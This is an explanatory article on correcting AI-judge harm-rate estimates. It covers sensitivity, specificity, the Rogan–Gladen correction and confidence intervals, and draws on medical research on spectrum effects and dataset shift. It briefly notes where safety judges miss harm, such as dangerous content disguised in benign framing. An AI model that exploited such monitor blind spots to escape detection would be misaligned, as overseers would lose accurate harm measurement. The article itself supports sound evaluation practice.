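# Spectrum effects: why an AI judge's validated accuracy may not hold on deployment traffic

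## AI judges, their error rates and the corrected harm rate

An AI judge is a language model or classifier that reads another AI system's output and labels it harmful or harmless. AI developers use judges to estimate how often their models misbehave, because people can read only a small part of what a widely used chatbot writes. Judges make mistakes, so developers measure a judge's error rates against human labels on a small set of outputs, then use those rates to correct the count of harmful outputs in real traffic. This correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on real traffic as on the small set. An AI judge is in effect a diagnostic test, and medical researchers have known since the 1970s that this assumption can fail for such tests because their error rates shift with the kinds of patients who take them, which is called the spectrum effect.

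### What a judge counts

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The judges ran on GPT-5 Thinking, with a separate prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and labelled only the last reply in each conversation. In traffic from one release, GPT-5.4, they flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000 for self-harm and 110.2 per 100,000 for disallowed sexual content.

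Those numbers are flagged rates, meaning the share of outputs that the judge marks as harmful. The harm rate is the share that really is harmful, and the two are equal only if the judge is perfect or its mistakes happen to cancel out. Williams and colleagues say their own rates come from measurement procedures that "may be imperfect". Judge errors matter more when the harm is rarer. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar judge over roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. One flag in a sample of that size is a rate of 0.001%, so a few mistaken flags could make up the whole estimate for a rare category.

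Correcting the harm rate for the judge's mistakes requires two sets of outputs. Deployment traffic consists of the real outputs whose harm rate the developer wants to know, and almost none of them have human labels. The validation set is much smaller, and every output in it has both the judge's label and a reference label, a human or expert verdict that stands in for the truth. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain that evaluators want both sets because the small one alone gives a noisy estimate and the large one alone gives a biased one. The standard correction assumes that reference labels are correct, although they can be wrong too.

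Developers sometimes summarise the check as the share of cases on which the judge and humans agree. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives 75% agreement for a judge of factual accuracy. Developers cannot use an agreement figure to correct a flagged rate, because it does not separate false alarms from misses. Agreement can also be high for a useless judge. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the reference labels 98% of the time.

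### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

A two-by-two table shows the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Suppose a developer runs the judge on 700 outputs, of which the reference labels mark 200 as harmful and 500 as harmless.

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 180 | 10 |
| Judge does not flag | 20 | 490 |
| Total | 200 | 500 |

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, 180/200 = 0.90. The other 0.10 is the miss rate. Specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless outputs that the judge leaves unflagged, 490/500 = 0.98, and the other 0.02 is the false-positive rate. Each figure comes from a single column, so if the developer had included 2,000 harmful outputs of the same sort instead of 200, the estimate of sensitivity would be about the same but more precise.

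Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which for this judge is 0.88. It equals the gap between how often the judge flags harmful outputs and how often it flags harmless ones (0.90 − 0.02). A perfect test scores 1, and a test that flags both groups equally often scores 0. Weisstein, in *Youden's J Statistic*, traces the index to a 1950 paper by W. J. Youden.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes a real table of this kind. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, so "similar" here corresponds to "harmful". It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The study then used those figures, from 164 pairs, to correct the judge's counts in a collection of 65,704 pairs.

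### From the flagged rate to the harm rate

Write θ for the harm rate and p for the flagged rate. Flags come from two places. A share θ of the traffic is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction Se of it. The remaining 1 − θ is harmless, and the judge flags a fraction 1 − Sp of that by mistake. So:

p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in θ gives:

p = θ(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

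and solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), which calls the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works out how to use it with language-model judges. Its formula is for the share of correct answers, but the algebra is the same for the share of harmful ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a more readable version, which subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged rate, then divides the result by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. The subtraction removes the flags that the judge would raise on entirely harmless traffic. The divisor is Youden's J, because each extra percentage point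 of harm raises the flagged rate by only J points.

Take the judge from the table and let it flag 3.76% of deployment traffic. Then:

θ = (0.0376 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0176 / 0.88 = 0.02

The harm rate is 2%, little more than half the flagged rate. Among 100,000 outputs, 2,000 are harmful, and the judge flags 1,800 of them. It also flags 1,960 of the 98,000 harmless outputs. More than half of the flags are false, even though the judge has 98% specificity, because harmless outputs are so much more common than harmful ones.

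The raw rate can also be too low, because false positives raise it and misses lower it. Lee and colleagues show that the flagged rate overstates harm until the true rate reaches (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), and understates it beyond that. This threshold is one in six for the judge in the example, but it can be very low for an insensitive judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in AI agents that handle transactions. A flagged rate of 10% from such a judge would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on its exact sensitivity and specificity. The paper gives this range only as an order of magnitude, because it measured sensitivity per defect pattern and the flagged rate per conversation turn. On one body of traffic the judge flagged nothing, so no correction can recover the defect rate there.

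The formula also fails when J is zero, because its denominator is then zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the test then gives the same share of positives whatever the true rate, so the share carries no information about that rate. A J just above zero is not much better, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the uncertainty can grow sharply as J shrinks.

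The correction can also produce impossible harm rates. The corrected rate is negative when the flagged rate is below the false-positive rate, and over 100% when the flagged rate is above the sensitivity (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020, *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*). *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits whether the items that language models recommend exist in a given catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Analysts usually clip impossible rates to 0 or 1, which discards a warning. Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible rate may mean that the validation data do not apply to the population under study.

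### What the confidence interval covers

The corrected rate depends on three estimated quantities (p, Se and Sp), and the usual confidence interval allows for sampling error in all three. Its core is this variance, which Rogan and Gladen derived and Lee and colleagues reuse:

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of traffic outputs the judge labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the validation set. The first term shrinks as the judge labels more traffic, which is inexpensive. The other two shrink only as people label more outputs for the validation set.

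For the worked example, with 100,000 judged outputs and the 700 human labels in the table, the standard error is 0.70 percentage points. Almost all of it comes from uncertainty in the specificity estimate. If the developer knew both error rates exactly, the standard error would be 0.07 points. Lee and colleagues recommend Lang and Reiczigel's version of the interval, which adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each proportion to make the interval more reliable in small samples. Even with 700 labels, that interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.2%.

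In the HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as their example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 points, larger than the estimate itself, mainly because specificity was estimated from just 32 people without HIV. When harm is rare, the precision of a corrected harm rate therefore depends mostly on how many harmless outputs are labelled. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a labelling budget between harmful and harmless outputs after a small pilot.

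At the rates OpenAI reports, ruling out false positives as the explanation takes many labels. For a flagged rate of 3.7 in 100,000, a developer would need about 80,000 validation conversations labeled harmless, even if the judge flagged none of them. With fewer, the 95% upper limit on the judge's false-positive rate would be above the flagged rate. The error bars that Williams and colleagues draw around their rates are binomial, so they reflect the number of conversations but not the judge's mistakes.

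The corrected interval works well when its assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, using 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. The corrected interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates. Flor and colleagues, using nearly a million simulated data sets, found that older intervals for the Rogan–Gladen estimate contained the true rate too rarely, but that the Lang–Reiczigel interval contained it as often as it should. Lee and colleagues also tested their interval on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The interval contained the true value between 95% and 99% of the time for all six models.

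In all of those tests, the validation labels and the traffic came from the same source. The simulations generated both sets with the same sensitivity and specificity, and the Chatbot Arena test randomly split one pool of votes, using a tenth for validation and the rest to represent traffic. The variance formula does not account for differences between the two sets. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.98 on the validation set but 0.99 on the real traffic. If the judge flags 3.76% of that traffic, the true harm rate is 3.1%, but the developer reports 2%. A hundred times as many labels from the same validation source would narrow the interval to roughly 1.8–2.2%, which excludes the true rate.

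The main alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction is prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average over the traffic and adds the mean error in the validation set (reference label minus judge label). In the worked example, the judge would flag 1.76 percentage points too many on average in a random sample of the traffic, so the corrected rate is 3.76% minus 1.76 points, which is again 2%. Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples when the labelled outputs are a random part of the same data, which assumes that the validation set and the traffic are alike.

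Researchers who use the Rogan–Gladen correction acknowledge that it relies on sensitivity and specificity holding in the data being corrected. Edwards and colleagues require estimates that are "transportable" to the main study, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* lists among its limitations the assumption that both measures stay constant across all 65,704 pairs. How safe this assumption is depends on whether sensitivity and specificity are properties of the judge alone or of the judge and the cases together. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975), in an introduction to medical decision making, wrote that these measures "are fixed" for tests with two outcomes, in contrast to tests with an adjustable cut-off. People often talk about AI judges as if their sensitivity were fixed in a broader sense, so that a judge "has" a sensitivity of 0.90 much as a ruler has a length. But the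 0.90 in the table came from 180 flags on 200 particular outputs, and another 200 might have been harder to recognise.

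## Why a test's error rates change with the cases it is given

By the late 1970s, doctors had adopted many diagnostic tests that did well in early studies but then proved worthless in practice. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed a series of studies to find out why. Their examples included the carcinoembryonic antigen test, which measures a blood protein that doctors hoped would reveal bowel cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, a blood test for bacterial infection.

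They found two faults in the way researchers had evaluated such tests. Some studies covered too narrow a range of patients. If a study compares people who are plainly ill with people who are plainly well, it will report high sensitivity and specificity because it contains no difficult cases. In other studies, the person reading the test knew the diagnosis, or the person making the diagnosis knew the test result, so the test and the diagnosis agreed more often than they should have. A developer would repeat the second mistake by showing human labellers the AI judge's verdict before they gave their own.

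Later writers called the problem with the range of patients "spectrum bias", a phrase that Ransohoff and Feinstein did not use. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum Bias or Spectrum Effect?*, proposed "spectrum effect" instead. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, agree, because they think differences between groups of patients are an inherent part of testing. A study can measure a test's sensitivity correctly in its own patients and still give the wrong figure for patients elsewhere, whereas the word "bias" suggests that somebody measured badly.

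In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect. They reserve "spectrum bias" for differences that also change what a result implies about a patient's chance of being ill. That distinction is less helpful for estimating a harm rate. Suppose a judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate both double on new traffic. A flagged output is as likely to be harmful as before, but the judge flags twice as many outputs, and a developer who corrects the flag rate using the old sensitivity and false-positive rate will report more than twice the true harm rate.

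### Severity and the chance of detection

Many diseases come in degrees. Doctors diagnose diabetes when a person's fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L, and a diabetic's true level may be 7.1 or 15. Any test has some measurement error. A small error can put the person at 7.1 on the wrong side of the cut-off, but not the person at 15. Likewise, below the cut-off, someone at 6.9 is much more likely to get a false positive than someone at 5. As Usher-Smith and colleagues explain, a test's overall performance therefore depends on how many of the people tested are close to the cut-off.

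Suppose that a test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and that its cut-off is exactly at the diagnostic line. The test then detects 69% of cases half a unit above the line and 98% of cases two units above it. If nine in ten of the sick people are two units above the line and the rest are half a unit above it, the sensitivity is 95%. If those proportions are reversed, the sensitivity is 72%, even though the test's measurement error is the same in both groups.

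Outputs from an AI system vary in the same way. Some go slightly beyond what a harm policy allows and others go far beyond it. Let x stand for how harmful an output looks to the judge, and let d(x) be the probability that the judge flags an output with that value. Write f₁(x) for the distribution of x among the harmful outputs and f₀(x) for its distribution among the harmless ones. Then:

Se = ∫ d(x)·f₁(x) dx

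Sp = ∫ [1 − d(x)]·f₀(x) dx

Sensitivity is the judge's average chance of flagging the harmful outputs it is given. Specificity is its average chance of not flagging the harmless ones. The function d depends on the judge, including its prompt and threshold, while f₁ and f₀ depend on the outputs. Changing either distribution can therefore change the error rates even if the judge stays the same.

If the outputs fall into a few kinds, each with its own error rates, the integrals become weighted averages:

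Se = Σ wₖ·Seₖ

Sp = Σ vₖ·Spₖ

Here wₖ is the share of harmful outputs that are in kind k, and vₖ is the share of harmless outputs that are in kind k. Together these weights are the case mix. *Spectrum bias*, an article for family doctors, defines the term as the effect of a change in case mix on a test's performance. It warns that studies usually report a weighted average over a broad population, but a doctor needs the figure for the patient's group.

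An AI judge's sensitivity depends on how visible the harm in an output is, which is not quite the same as how severe it is. In medicine, advanced disease is usually easier to detect, but a very dangerous output can be hard to recognise, for example if it gives correct instructions for making a poison in the language of a cookery lesson.

Specificity depends on how many of the negative cases resemble positive ones. B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP), a hormone that doctors measure to detect heart failure, can also be high in people with kidney failure or high blood pressure in the lungs. The Breathing Not Properly study tested BNP in emergency patients who were short of breath and found a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 76%. Among patients whose doctors were unsure of the diagnosis, sensitivity was similar, at 88%, but specificity was only 55%. The equivalent for an AI judge is a hard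 negative, a harmless output that resembles a harmful one, such as a careful answer to a nurse's question about overdose thresholds.

### Two populations with the same prevalence

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated the effect, using an approach similar to one Brenner and Gefeller published in 1997. Each simulated person has a true value X and has the disease if X is at least 7. The test measures X with some error.

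In the first scenario, X follows a single bell curve, so many people are close to the line. Sliding the curve downwards makes the disease rarer. It also leaves the remaining sick people closer to the line and moves the healthy people further from it, so sensitivity falls and specificity rises. Both vary by about 30% over the simulated range of prevalence.

In the second scenario, the distribution of X has two separate humps, one for the healthy and one for the sick, with few people in between. When 20% of people in each population have the disease, the test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% in the single-curve population, compared with 98% and 99% in the two-hump population. The false-positive rate is therefore 5% in the single-curve population and 1% in the two-hump population. Usher-Smith and colleagues say that a two-hump population could arise when researchers take their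 sick patients from a hospital and their healthy ones from the community.

They also show how this affects a single patient. A family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection, and about 10% of his patients with coughs and colds have one. He finds two published evaluations. One compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic and reports 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. With those figures, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of having a bacterial infection. The other tested people in the general population and reports a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers the chance to 50%. The doctor might prescribe antibiotics at 78% but hesitate at 50%.

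The example is hypothetical, but its orthopaedic patients illustrate a common problem with comparison groups. They have no reason to have a sore throat, so testing them shows little about how often the test gives false alarms in people with sore throats.

### A running example with two kinds of traffic

The same arithmetic applies to an AI judge. Suppose 98% of a chatbot's traffic is ordinary conversation, such as coding, recipes and homework, and 2% is about sensitive topics such as weapons, drugs and self-harm. The numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern is plausible. On sensitive topics, harmful answers tend to be explicit and the judge catches 99% of them, but it also flags 5% of harmless answers because many look suspicious. In ordinary traffic, it flags only 0.1% of harmless answers, but it catches only 60% of harmful ones because the harm is harder to see, as when a dangerous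 drug dose appears in the middle of a long answer about travel.

The true harm rate is 0.2%. Harm is much more concentrated in the sensitive traffic, where 3% of outputs are harmful, compared with 0.14% of the ordinary ones. But there is so much ordinary traffic that it contains 70% of all the harm. For a million outputs:

| | Ordinary | Sensitive topics | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
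| Harmless outputs | 978,600 | 19,400 | 998,000 |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.717 |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 5% | 0.195% |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 840 | 594 | 1,434 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 979 | 970 | 1,949 |

The figures for all traffic are weighted averages from the formulas above. Sensitivity is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.717. The false-positive rate is close to the rate for ordinary outputs because they make up 98% of harmless outputs, but half of the false alarms come from the other 2%, which are on sensitive topics.

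Now suppose the developer builds a validation set. Harmful outputs are easiest to find where harm is common, so 80% of the harmful examples come from sensitive topics. The developer also wants the harmless examples to be challenging, and takes half of them from sensitive topics. On this set:

Se = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.912

1 − Sp = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 2.55%

In validation the judge misses about 9% of harmful outputs, but on real traffic it misses 28%. Its false alarm rate on harmless outputs is thirteen times as high in validation as in deployment. These gaps can arise even if every reference label is correct, because the judge's error rates within each kind of traffic are the same in both settings and only the mix of traffic differs. With the validation error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a harm rate below zero.

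The studies that Ransohoff and Feinstein criticised overstated both sensitivity and specificity, because both their sick and their healthy patients were easy to classify. This validation set also overstates sensitivity, because its harmful outputs are unusually easy to classify, but it understates specificity, because its harmless outputs are unusually hard. So a developer cannot assume that a judge will look better in validation than in use.

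### How far accuracy moves in medical studies

Medical researchers have measured how much a test's sensitivity and specificity differ between studies. Studies often describe their patients poorly, but most report how many had the disease, so researchers have mainly looked at whether accuracy changes with prevalence.

A 2013 analysis covered 23 meta-analyses, each pooling 10 to 39 studies of one test, for a total of 416 studies. It left out studies that had recruited sick and healthy people separately, because their researchers had set the prevalence themselves. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that prevalence was significantly associated with sensitivity or specificity in about one in three of the meta-analyses. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend. Some differences were large. In studies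 of spiral CT scans for blood clots in the lung, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%.

A much larger analysis followed in 2023, with 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. It divided the studies in each meta-analysis into four groups by prevalence. The odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest-prevalence group as in the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in low-prevalence studies, those ratios would mean roughly 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity in high-prevalence ones, which would double the false-positive rate. Of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied the data, only 14 discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy.

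These averages suggest that a test will be less sensitive and more specific where disease is rare than where it is common. Textbooks apply this simple rule to referral. Family doctors see mild and early disease, and specialists see the patients whom family doctors found worrying, so a test should be less sensitive and more specific before referral than after it.

Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, checked this directly by comparing the accuracy of thirteen tests in patients before and after referral, using 156 studies from nine systematic reviews. The tests included symptoms such as weight loss, laboratory tests, a dementia questionnaire and ultrasound. None of the thirteen followed the textbook pattern of lower sensitivity and higher specificity before referral. Seven showed the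 reverse, four were worse on both measures before referral, and two were better on both. Some of the differences in sensitivity were large. The sensitivity of coughing fits as a sign of whooping cough was 30 percentage points higher before referral than after it, while that of ultrasound for sinusitis was 22 points lower.

Some of this is probably noise, since several comparisons had only three or four studies in one of the settings. For six of the seven tests based on signs and symptoms, the confidence intervals for the two settings overlapped. The exception was loss of smell as a sign of COVID-19. But Vijfschagt and colleagues give reasons why the rule might fail. A family doctor who is afraid of missing a cancer may call a mole suspicious on slight evidence, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Specialists may see more of the ambiguous moles, because family doctors can deal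 with the obvious ones.

In the notation above, the family doctor's caution changes d, the chance of flagging a given case, whereas the ambiguous moles change the case mix. An AI judge with a fixed model, prompt and threshold should have a stable d, so the medical figures may overstate how much case mix alone would move its error rates. But a developer's validation set may differ from real traffic far more than one clinic's patients differ from another's. The size of the medical effects is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect for judges. Their inconsistent direction is more informative, because it means a developer cannot correct for a change of setting with a standard adjustment.

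### When the aim is to estimate prevalence

Most of this research is about diagnosing individual patients, but an AI developer wants to estimate a harm rate. The closest medical equivalent is a survey that estimates how common an infection is.

Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, compared two groups of patients with indigestion, 106 in Portugal and 102 in Mozambique. The same pathologists used the same method to look for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in both groups' samples under the microscope. The researchers checked the pathologists' findings against PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA. The pathologists found the bacterium in 100 of the 104 infected Portuguese patients (96.2%) but only 63 of the 95 infected Mozambicans (66.3%).

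The likely reason is that the Mozambican infections were lighter. Among patients who tested positive by both methods, 20.6% of the Mozambicans had a low density of bacteria, compared with 5.0% of the Portuguese, and the infections the pathologists missed may have been lighter still. The Portuguese patients were also mostly male shipyard workers, while the Mozambicans were hospital outpatients, and the laboratories prepared the samples for PCR differently. Lunet and colleagues argue that if the Mozambican PCR had missed infections, the true gap in sensitivity would be wider.

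Microscopy detected infection in 63.7% of the Mozambican patients, and PCR detected it in 93.1%. A researcher who corrected the microscopy figure with the Portuguese sensitivity would get 66% at most, still about 27 points below the PCR figure. The Portuguese validation was sound, and the correction would fail only because the Mozambican infections were different from the Portuguese ones.

The COVID-19 pandemic made the problem familiar to many more researchers. To estimate how many people had been infected, public health agencies tested blood samples for antibodies and corrected the results for test errors. *Universal PCR and antibody testing demonstrate little to no transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, a survey of a rural town, notes that developers had generally measured these tests' accuracy only on severe infections. Most infections in the community were mild or had no symptoms, and mild infections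 may leave fewer antibodies. The organisers of *Corona Immunitas*, a Swiss programme of antibody surveys, concluded that most validation studies were probably substantially biased, partly because of their patient spectrum, and that this made corrected estimates uncertain.

Wiens, Mawien and colleagues (2021), in *Seroprevalence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 IgG in Juba*, worked out how much the case mix mattered in Juba, the capital of South Sudan. They tested 2,214 people there, and 22.3% had antibody levels above the cut-off. To check specificity, they used 104 blood samples collected in Juba in 2015, before the virus existed. Those samples had higher background antibody levels than samples from Boston, where researchers had originally validated the test, so the team set the cut-off high enough that none of the old Juba samples would test positive.

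Wiens and colleagues had no local data for sensitivity, because nobody had taken blood from confirmed COVID-19 patients in Juba. All their confirmed cases came from Boston, and some had been hospitalized. They therefore built artificial validation sets by resampling the Boston patients in the proportions they expected in Juba, 80% mild and 20% severe. The test's sensitivity averaged 65.5% on those sets, and they estimated that 38.3% of the city had been infected.

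They then varied the assumption. The estimate was 35.5% if 60% of infections were mild, and 45.9% if all were, with a 95% interval from 35.9% to 61.0%. The blood samples from Juba and the Boston patients' measurements were the same each time. The estimate moved by ten points because the researchers changed wₖ, the share of each kind of case among the infected. They could not tell from their data which share was right, but only 5% of the people who tested positive remembered a respiratory illness since April, which suggests that the share of mild cases was very high.

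Borderline cases can be a large part of a realistic sample. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* used a randomly selected population sample and, to illustrate the effect, removed everyone whose result on a more exact laboratory test was neither clearly negative nor clearly positive. This excluded 241 of 856 people, more than a quarter. A validation study that recruits only clear cases also excludes borderline ones, even if it doesn't report an exclusion. *Serology Assays Used in SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence Surveys Worldwide*, a review, concludes that sensitivity and specificity are not true parameters of a test, since they vary with the samples used to measure them. It recommends third-party evaluations on representative populations over manufacturers' figures.

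### Why accuracy varies with prevalence

Across the thousands of studies in the large meta-analyses, sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, and researchers disagree about why. Prevalence alone cannot change either one, because sensitivity is calculated only from sick people and specificity only from healthy people.

One view is that the association comes largely from the way people choose tests. *Why sensitivity and specificity were 'associated with' prevalence*, a letter to the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* about the analysis of 6,909 studies, points out that those studies cover different tests for different diseases, and that a study of lung clots has no logical link to one of stomach bacteria. It adds that low-prevalence settings require very high specificity. When a disease is rare, false alarms easily outnumber true cases, so doctors have good reason to use a more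 specific test or a stricter cut-off. Prevalence and specificity would then be linked across studies even if every test's accuracy were fixed.

This can explain only part of the pattern. The 2023 analysis ranked studies by prevalence within each meta-analysis, so it mostly compared studies of similar tests for the same disease. Studies of the same test can still use different cut-offs, and the researchers accept that this may have contributed. The letter also repeats the traditional teaching that sensitivity can depend on the spectrum of disease while specificity should be the same everywhere. The BNP results are hard to reconcile with this, as is the 2013 analysis, which found prevalence linked to specificity more often than to sensitivity.

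Errors in the reference diagnosis may also make a test's estimated error rates change with prevalence. Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025), in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated 10,000 studies of 500 people each, with true prevalence ranging from 10% to 90%. In one set, the test's true sensitivity and specificity were both fixed at 90%. When the reference diagnosis was perfect, the estimates showed no association with prevalence. When it was imperfect, estimated sensitivity rose strongly with prevalence (a rank correlation of about 0.86) and estimated specificity fell even more consistently (between −0.94 and −0.98).

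In one of their settings, the reference diagnosis detects 80% of true cases and wrongly labels 5% of healthy people as sick. If 10% of people are sick, more than a third of those the reference labels as sick are healthy. The test correctly clears most of these healthy people, but the researcher counts each of those correct results as a miss, so the test's sensitivity appears to be 61%. If 90% of people are sick, nearly all the positive labels are right and sensitivity appears to be 89%. Apparent specificity falls from 88% to 38%, because most of the people labelled healthy are now sick.

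This matters for AI judges because human labellers make mistakes too, and harm is much rarer than any disease in those simulations. In the running example, suppose labellers recognise 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones as harmful, independently of the judge. In a random sample of traffic, about 85% of the outputs they label harmful would in fact be harmless, and the judge's sensitivity would appear to be about 11%, though it is really 72%. On a validation set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the same labelling errors would barely change the estimate of sensitivity. A developer who compared the two estimates could easily mistake labelling errors for a spectrum effect.

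Lu and colleagues also simulated a real spectrum effect. They gave the test 80% sensitivity and specificity in one group of patients and 90% in another, and varied the mix of the two groups from study to study. With a perfect reference diagnosis, this alone produced no association between accuracy and prevalence. An association appeared only when the characteristic that distinguished the groups also affected how common the disease was. Their example is HIV in children, which weakens the immune reaction that a tuberculosis skin test relies on and also makes tuberculosis more likely. In places with more HIV, the disease should be more common and the test less sensitive, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. In the matching simulation, the rank correlation between prevalence and sensitivity was about −0.6.

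That result fits with the simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, although the two may seem to conflict. When they shifted the bell curve, they changed both how many people were sick and how close the sick people were to the line. Severity affected both prevalence and accuracy, as HIV does in the tuberculosis example.

Lu and colleagues then removed the associations statistically. To correct for errors in the reference diagnosis, they used a latent class model, which treats the true condition as unknown and estimates the errors of both tests together. To correct for differences between groups of patients, they analysed the groups separately. Both methods worked in simulated meta-analyses of 100 studies. But the simulations mostly contained one problem at a time, and the researchers knew which characteristic divided the patients. The simulations show what can produce the association, but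 not how much each cause contributed to it in the 6,909 real studies, where few researchers recorded the details needed to find out.

A difference in prevalence is therefore a reason to suspect that the case mix has changed, but the mix can also change while prevalence stays the same. In the running example, suppose the harm rate stays at 0.2% but the share of the harm that occurs in ordinary traffic falls from 70% to 30%. The judge's sensitivity rises from 0.717 to 0.873, and a developer who tracked only the harm rate would see no change.

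## What must stay the same for a correction to carry over

To correct a flagged rate, a developer applies numbers from the validation set to deployment traffic, so the result is right only if those numbers are the same in both. The Rogan–Gladen correction reuses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are probabilities of a verdict given the truth, or P(flag | truth). A developer could instead reuse the probability that an output is harmful given the judge's verdict, P(truth | flag). In the earlier table of 700 validation outputs, 180 of the judge's 190 flags were correct (95%), and 20 of the 510 unflagged outputs were harmful (4%). Weighting those two percentages by the flagged and unflagged shares of deployment traffic also gives a harm rate. Which method works depends on what has changed between validation and deployment.

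### Three kinds of change

Machine-learning researchers call it "quantification" when they use an imperfect classifier to estimate how common a class is in unlabelled data. They call the Rogan–Gladen correction "adjusted classify and count". *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sorts the possible changes in the data by which probabilities stay the same.

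In a prevalence shift, harmful outputs become more or less common, but the outputs within each class stay the same. Sensitivity and specificity are averages within a class, so they do not change, but P(truth | flag), the probability that a flag is correct, does. A flag from the same judge is correct 95% of the time in the 700-output validation set, where 29% of outputs are harmful, and 48% of the time in traffic where 2% are harmful.

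In a change of case mix, the harm policy and the reference label for any given text stay the same, but the texts within a class are different. González and colleagues give the example of ecologists who count plankton in photographs and group many species into a few classes. When one species multiplies, its class grows and also changes in make-up. This kind of change alters a judge's sensitivity, specificity or both. It usually alters P(truth | flag) too, although that can happen to stay the same, as in the earlier example where a judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate both doubled.

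The definition of harm can also change. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen when classes depend on a frame of reference, as harmfulness depends on a policy. In the running example, the judge flags 970 harmless outputs on sensitive topics per million outputs. Suppose a stricter policy counts 500 of those as harmful. The harm rate rises from 0.2% to 0.25%, sensitivity rises from 72% to 77%, and the share of flags that are correct rises from 42% to 57%. But the outputs and the judge are the same, so the flagged rate does not change, and a correction that used to give the right answer will still give 0.2%. González and colleagues know of no quantification method that handles this kind of change, so the developer needs new labels.

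| Change | P(flag given truth) | P(truth given flag) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | Same | Changes |
| Change of case mix within a class | Changes | Usually changes |
| Change in what counts as harmful | Changes | Changes |

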